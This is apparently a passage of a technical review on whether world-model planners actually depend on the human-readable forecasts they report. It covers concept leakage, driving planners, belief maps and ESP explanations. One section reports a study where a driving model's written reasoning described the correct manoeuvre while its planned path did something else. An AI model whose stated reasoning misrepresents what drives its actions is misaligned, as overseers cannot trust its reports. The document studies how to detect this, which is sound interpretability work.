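The classifier results show that an accurate readout can hide large differences inside a model, and that reporting a different quantity can reveal them. The leakage scores don't transfer directly to most world models. In a concept bottleneck model, the final answer depends on the concept predictions, but a collision head usually sits beside the planner, which reads the latent directly. Koh and colleagues also trained classifiers with this side-by-side arrangement and noted that changing the concept predictions would not affect the final answer.

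The classifiers also describe an existing picture. They don't predict the effects of actions or run for many steps on their own predictions, so they provide no evidence about a predictor that gets a head's output right but the rest of the future wrong.

*Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) comes closer by putting a concept layer inside a Dreamer-type world model. The prediction networks and the policy both take as input vectors for the named concepts and a separate vector for everything else. A training penalty separates the named concepts from the rest. The classifier results are a reason to test this design for leakage. Parisini and colleagues found that similar concept vectors leaked, and Mahinpei and colleagues found that decorrelating concept representations didn't prevent leakage.

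*Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) compared a joint concept bottleneck with one that used a stop-gradient, in a cooking game with several agents. The two versions earned similar rewards, which the paper takes as a sign that the joint version wasn't exploiting its concept predictions. This is weak evidence, because classifiers with equal accuracy can leak very different amounts of extra information through their concept predictions, and sequential training can leak too.

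### When a head makes a forecast readable

The main argument for accepting these risks is that without joint training, there may be no readable forecast at all. Koh and colleagues found that linear probes on ordinary classifiers predicted concepts less accurately than concept bottleneck models did. On X-rays, the probes had a concept error of 0.68, compared with about 0.53 for the bottleneck models. On birds, the probes got 9% of the concepts wrong, compared with 3%. Zhu and colleagues give a stronger example from world models, where probes could barely locate the controlled ball until a joint head had shaped the latent.

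Tan and colleagues found that giving a model touch readings may not be enough for a linear probe to recover an object's stiffness. When their model received touch readings but didn't have to predict them, the probe failed (R² = −0.01). R² was 0.43 for a model that had to predict future touch from pictures alone, and 0.50 for one that both received and predicted touch. Removing the moments of contact from the touch loss eliminated the improvement.

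Stiffness also affected the forecasts more than mass or drag did, because the peak contact force was a prediction target. This is a reason to train heads on future consequences instead of fixed properties. A model can report a ball's weight by storing it and copying it forward, but predicting the force of a future impact requires some part of the model to compute how the weight or stiffness will affect it. Engineers would still need to keep the head small, so that it can't do this calculation itself, and check its reports against separately decoded positions or speeds.

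## Can a planner be made to depend on the consequences it reports?

Engineers can make a planner depend on the consequences it reports by computing its score only from those consequences. In the few experiments with such designs, planners have performed well when the reported quantities covered what the task required. A joint head or a probe doesn't create this dependence on its own, because a plan depends on a report only if changing the report can change the plan.

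### Reports that the planner ignores

The standard method described in *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) scores each plan only from its last predicted latent, as LeWorldModel's planner does. Training a joint head may have changed the latents, and therefore which plan is chosen, but the score doesn't include the head's output, so a warning from the head has no effect on the choice.

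*PARA-Drive* (Weng, Ivanovic and colleagues, 2024) describes a self-driving system in which a shared network turns camera images into a grid of features representing the scene from above. One module uses these features to map the road, another to predict how other road users will move, a third to predict which areas they will occupy, and a fourth to plan the car's path. All four modules train together, but the planner doesn't receive the outputs of the other three, so engineers can switch those off at run time without stopping the planner. With them off, the system runs 2.77 times as fast as UniAD, the earlier system it builds on.

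The other modules still matter during training. In a version where the planner read only the shared features, leaving out occupancy prediction raised the collision rate from 0.20% to 0.64%, and leaving out motion prediction raised it to 0.60%. Leaving out mapping didn't increase collisions, but it raised the rate of planned points in the wrong lane from 1.20% to 3.03%.

Suppose the motion module predicts that the car ahead will brake, and PARA-Drive plans to slow down. The forecast and the plan may well be related, because both come from the same features. But PARA-Drive would plan the same path even if the motion module had wrongly predicted that the car would speed up, so we can't treat the forecast as the reason for the plan.

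Weng and colleagues also tested planners that did depend on the other modules. Each planner received a driving command, such as "turn left", and either one module's readable output or that module's internal features. The table gives collision rates and the average distance from the path a human driver took.

| Module | Planner receives readable output | Planner receives internal features |
|---|---|---|
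| Motion prediction | 0.97%, 1.10 m | 0.14%, 0.54 m |
| Mapping | 1.22%, 1.59 m | 0.20%, 0.58 m |
| Occupancy prediction | 1.85%, 3.26 m | 0.38%, 0.78 m |

The readable outputs were much better than the driving command alone (5.88%, 4.66 m), but much worse than the internal features. Part of that last gap is probably because a road map doesn't show other cars. A planner that received all three readable outputs might have done better. These tests compared planned paths with recorded drives and never let the planner steer, so they don't show how the differences would affect actual driving.

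Using a forecast directly can also make plans worse. UniAD adjusts its planned path to avoid areas it predicts will be occupied. When Weng and colleagues removed this step, the collision rate fell from 0.40% to 0.16%. They found that the adjustment, which wasn't part of training, often produced zigzag paths near other objects.

A later design, in *Software-Hardware Co-optimization for Modular E2E AV Paradigm* (2026), connects the mapping, tracking and occupancy modules directly to the planner. But the connections carry internal features, so the planner still doesn't depend on the outputs people can read.

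### A report that comes before the plan

A planner may ignore the readable report it is given. Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, tested driving models that receive camera images and a text description of the car's speed, past movement and route. The models write out their reasoning and a decision, then output a path.

The researchers replaced the written decision with an incompatible one from another scene and let the model continue. The planning score in simulated driving fell only from 92.38 to 92.17, though it should have fallen sharply if the path depended on the decision. A model trained without images or written reasoning scored 92.54, so the text about the car's movement was enough to plan well on this test.

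In another test, Song and colleagues mirrored the sideways part of the car's past movement, so that a drift to the left became a drift to the right. The planned path changed direction too, but in every case they inspected, the written reasoning still described the correct manoeuvre.

These reports describe a scene and a decision rather than the predicted result of an action, but the same test works for a collision head.

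### Different futures with the same value

Some agents learn a Q-value for each action, which estimates the total future reward after taking it, and choose the action with the highest value. They don't compare imagined futures when they act. *What Did You Think Would Happen?* (Yau, Russell and Hadfield, 2020) argues that people cannot in general work backwards from these values to the outcomes behind them.

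Suppose a push earns 10 points if the ball reaches the goal, 4 if it stops short and −2 if it hits the block. One agent learned on a rough floor, where the ball always stopped short, so its Q-value for the push is 4. Another learned on a slippery floor, where the ball reached the goal half the time and hit the block the other half. Its Q-value is

0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−2) = 4

Both agents have a value of 4, but only the second agent's value includes a 50% chance of collision. Any method that receives only the number 4 must give the same explanation for both agents, so it will be wrong about at least one of them.

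Yau and colleagues prove their result with a simpler case, in which two routes lead to the same reward. The value of the starting position is 2 whichever route the agent takes, so the route can't be inferred from that value. Their theorem is that no explanation produced after training can resolve this ambiguity when an environment has several equally good policies.

The example shows only that the future can't be recovered from the value alone. A neural network's hidden layers may contain more information than its final output, and a probe might recover some of it. Someone who knows the rules of the environment can also simulate the agent's choices. Yau and colleagues object that a simulation shows what the agent will do now, which may differ from the experience that produced its values. If the second agent moved to the rough floor, a simulation would show the ball stopping short, although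 the agent's Q-value came from goals and collisions.

### Belief maps

They solve this by recording the expected outcomes during training. A belief map, H, stores how often the agent can expect to reach each situation after an action, with later visits discounted like later rewards. The table shows the two agents' maps for the push, without discounting.

| Event | Reward | Rough-floor agent | Slippery-floor agent |
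|---|---|---|---|
| Push | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Ball stops short | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Ball reaches the goal | 10 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Ball hits the block | −2 | 0 | 0.5 |

Multiplying each entry by its reward and adding the results gives 4 for both agents, but the maps show the different futures.

The agent updates both quantities after every step:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α)·Q(s, a) + α·[r + γ·Q(s′, a′)]

H(s, a) ← (1 − α)·H(s, a) + α·[1ₛₐ + γ·H(s′, a′)]

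Here r is the reward, s′ is the next situation, a′ is the action with the highest Q-value there, α is the learning rate and γ is the discount. The term 1ₛₐ adds one visit to the current situation and action. Multiplying the second line by the rewards gives the first. So if Q and H both start at zero, Q equals H multiplied by the rewards at the start and after every update.

This proof requires a table with a separate entry for every situation and action. It doesn't cover neural networks, which start from random values. Checking that H adds up to Q isn't enough to validate a network's map, because both maps in the table would pass that check for both agents.

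Yau and colleagues tested the method on blackjack, pole balancing and a taxi game. In blackjack, they compared a well-trained agent with one that had learned from a small, fixed set of games. The second agent's belief map showed that it stopped taking cards too early because it overestimated the chance of going bust. In the taxi game, the maps for the best and second-best actions showed two equally good routes.

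A belief map learns alongside the agent but doesn't change the Q-values, so it isn't a joint head in the sense used here. The theorem gives a reason to record outcomes during training, but it doesn't show that their gradients need to reach the agent. The agent also never uses the map to choose an action. In the table-based version, the map accurately accounts for the value behind a choice, but deleting it wouldn't change any choice.

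### Does the argument apply to world models?

A planner that runs a world model predicts a latent for each step it simulates, so people can try to read the future from those latents instead of reconstructing it from a score. Two plans with equal scores can still have visibly different rollouts.

The ambiguity returns when a planner uses a value function to estimate later rewards instead of imagining those steps. The survey *World Models* (2026) describes planners that score imagined rollouts with a reward predictor and a value function. Suppose a planner imagines five steps and uses a value function for everything after that. If the reward is the same at every step and the discount factor γ is 0.99, the later steps contribute 0.99⁵, or about 95%, of the total score. A readout of the five imagined steps would miss most of what the score depends on.

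The survey also covers agents that use imagined rollouts to train a policy, which then acts without planning. Engineers can run the world model on the policy's chosen action to get a prediction, but the policy didn't use that prediction to select the action. The rollouts used to train the policy may also have come from an earlier version of the model.

### Action values built from named predictions

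Lin, Lam and Fern (2020), in *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning via Embedded Self Predictions*, make the agent use its predictions. Their embedded self-prediction (ESP) model has two networks. The first predicts future totals for quantities that people have named, such as fuel use or damage to a base. The second, called the combiner, turns those predictions into a Q-value:

Q(s, a) = C(F₁(s, a), …, Fₙ(s, a))

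The combiner, C, has no other input, so two actions with identical predictions must have identical values.

Suppose the first network predicts the ball's progress in centimetres and the probability of a collision, and the combiner computes progress − 20 × collision probability.

| Push | Predicted progress | Predicted collision probability | Q-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 cm | 0.4 | 2 |
| B | 7 cm | 0.1 | 5 |

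The agent picks B, which leads by 3 points because it loses 3 on progress but gains 6 from its lower collision risk. If the collision prediction for A changed from 0.4 to 0.1, A's value would rise to 8 and the agent would pick A. The collision prediction therefore affects the choice, whether or not it is accurate.

Most combiners are nonlinear, so the importance of a prediction varies. Lin and colleagues therefore average the combiner's slope along a straight line between the two actions' predictions. Multiplying each average slope by the corresponding difference in predictions gives contributions that add up exactly to the difference in Q-values. They call an explanation with this property sound. To keep explanations short, they can show only the fewest advantages needed to outweigh all the disadvantages.

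The two networks have separate losses, so the first learns only to predict the named quantities, and errors in the Q-value train only the combiner. This is equivalent to a stop-gradient between them, and it means training doesn't reward the first network for hiding useful information in its predictions. But the predictions are for an agent that keeps choosing the actions with the highest Q-values, and those values depend on the predictions. Lin and colleagues prove that a table-based version still converges to the best policy if the named quantities are informative enough and the agent updates its training targets slowly enough.

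They compared ESP with DQN, a standard method for learning Q-values, over ten training runs in each of three games:

- **Lunar Lander and Cart Pole:** ESP and DQN performed about equally well by the end of training.
- **Tug of War, a strategy game:** An ESP agent with 17 named quantities won nearly every game, and did at least as well as DQN. A DQN agent with the same 17-number bottleneck, but no training on the named quantities, consistently failed to learn.

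Making the planner depend on the consequences it reports did not measurably reduce performance in these games. It does require people to choose the quantities and record them at every step, which was easy here because the simulators already provided them. The quantities also included many of the variables that determined the reward. If people leave out something the task requires, the agent may be unable to act on it.

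The explanations exposed some mistakes. Near the left edge of the track, the Cart Pole agent kept pushing the cart left because it gave too much weight to the pole's angle. In Tug of War, an agent had enough money to defend its lower base but saved it for an attack elsewhere, and lost in a way it never had against its training opponent.

ESP still has a milder version of the ambiguity that Yau and colleagues describe. A predicted total of 40 damage could mean 40 for certain, or a 40% chance of 100. The prediction also doesn't show when the damage will happen.

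### World models that plan with named consequences

Berg, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic World Models*, apply a similar idea to robots. Their model receives a picture, a sequence of actions and a question about what will be true afterwards, such as whether two blocks will be touching. The planner scores the actions by

V = Σ wᵢ·pᵢ

where pᵢ is the model's probability for the desired answer to question i, and wᵢ is a weight. For the main experiments, people chose the questions and weights in advance.

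On simple reaching and block-separating tasks, planning from these answers succeeded in 97–100% of trials. On harder tasks, a separate policy proposed actions and the planner adjusted them to raise the score, so the final plans depended on both the policy's proposals and the answers. Average success rose from 14.4% to 81.6% in one simulated environment and from 45.3% to 76.0% in another.

Berg and colleagues also built a planner that first generated a picture of the future and then answered questions about it. It did worse on every task, but people could compare its answers with the picture. The semantic model generates no picture and answers each question separately, so nothing in the score prevents two answers from describing incompatible futures.

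The best semantic models answered 93% and 97% of questions correctly in the two environments, and about 88% in both when colours or backgrounds changed. But these tests used actions from expert demonstrations. A planner that searches for high scores may find unusual actions for which the model gives wrong answers with high confidence. The training answers also came from the simulator's true state, which isn't available for real robots.

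Andreoni, Ronzani and colleagues (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Learning of Interpretable World Models*, make the whole latent readable. In their grid worlds, each number in the latent gives the degree to which a named statement is true, such as "the agent is in this cell" or "there is lava in this cell". The encoder learns to recognise these facts from pictures, using the rules of the game and a few labels per episode. The predictor applies rules that people wrote, so it needs no training. The planner then searches for actions that make the goal true in the imagined sequence.

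They compared this model with a version of LeWorldModel that planned using a reward head. A linear probe recovered the named facts from LeWorldModel's real latents about as accurately as the new encoder did, but the probe became less accurate as the rollouts got longer. In a game where the agent slides across ice, the new model solved every level and LeWorldModel solved 69.1%. When the planner could use only as many moves as the shortest solution, the new model still solved every level, while LeWorldModel solved 3.6%.

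The comparison favoured LeWorldModel in some ways, since it received rewards at every step and a new picture every five actions. But the new model had the exact rules, while LeWorldModel had to learn them, so the results don't show how much of the improvement came from using named facts. The method also requires a deterministic world in which every relevant fact is visible. If the rules are incomplete, the encoder could satisfy them while giving the facts the wrong meanings. For example, if the rules treated lava and pits identically, the encoder could confuse the two without increasing its loss.

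Other designs, such as the Dreamer-type model with a concept layer in *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change*, make only part of the latent readable. The model's policy may depend very little on the named concepts, because other information can reach the policy by an extra route, which Espinosa Zarlenga calls a bypass.

### When a named number contains something else

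Even without a bypass, a planner may use a number for something other than its stated meaning. Suppose a model outputs a collision probability of 0.101 when the block is on the left and 0.104 when it is on the right. Rounded for people to read, both are 10%, but a learned combiner could respond strongly to the third decimal place and choose a different push. The explanation would correctly attribute the choice to the collision prediction, even though the choice depended on the block's side. Lin and colleagues' definition of soundness doesn't exclude this, because it requires only that the contributions add up.

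*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) adds a training penalty to reduce such leakage in classifiers. The penalty pushes each part of the representation to keep only information about its own concept.

The stop-gradient in ESP removes one cause of leakage, but the combiner can still use information that is in the predictions by accident. A fixed scoring rule limits the effect of this information. In Berg and colleagues' weighted sum, a difference of 0.003 in a probability changes the score by 0.003 times that probability's weight, which matters only if two plans are nearly tied.

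Several tests can help determine whether a planner uses the reported quantities as intended:

- **Change one report.** If engineers raise a push's collision probability from 10% to 90%, the planner should become less likely to choose it.
- **Keep the reports fixed and change the other inputs.** If the plan changes, the planner has a bypass.
- **Round the reports to the precision that people see.** A large drop in performance suggests that the planner relied on hidden digits. Rounding also removes legitimate detail, so engineers should compare the drop with that of a planner given the true quantities, rounded in the same way.

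*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measures leakage in classifiers as any accuracy above the maximum achievable from the true concepts. Similarly, if perfect knowledge of the named quantities allowed a planner to succeed at most 80% of the time, a planner that succeeded 90% of the time must have used other information. A success rate below 80% wouldn't rule out leakage, because prediction errors could hide its benefit.

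A planner can pass all these tests and still rely on a report that contradicts the rest of the predicted latent. For example, the head may report a low collision probability for a push while the predicted position implies a collision. A planner that scores only the head's output will treat that push as safe. Andreoni and colleagues' model avoids this particular conflict because its planner and predictor use the same named facts, but it works only where people can write down all the rules.
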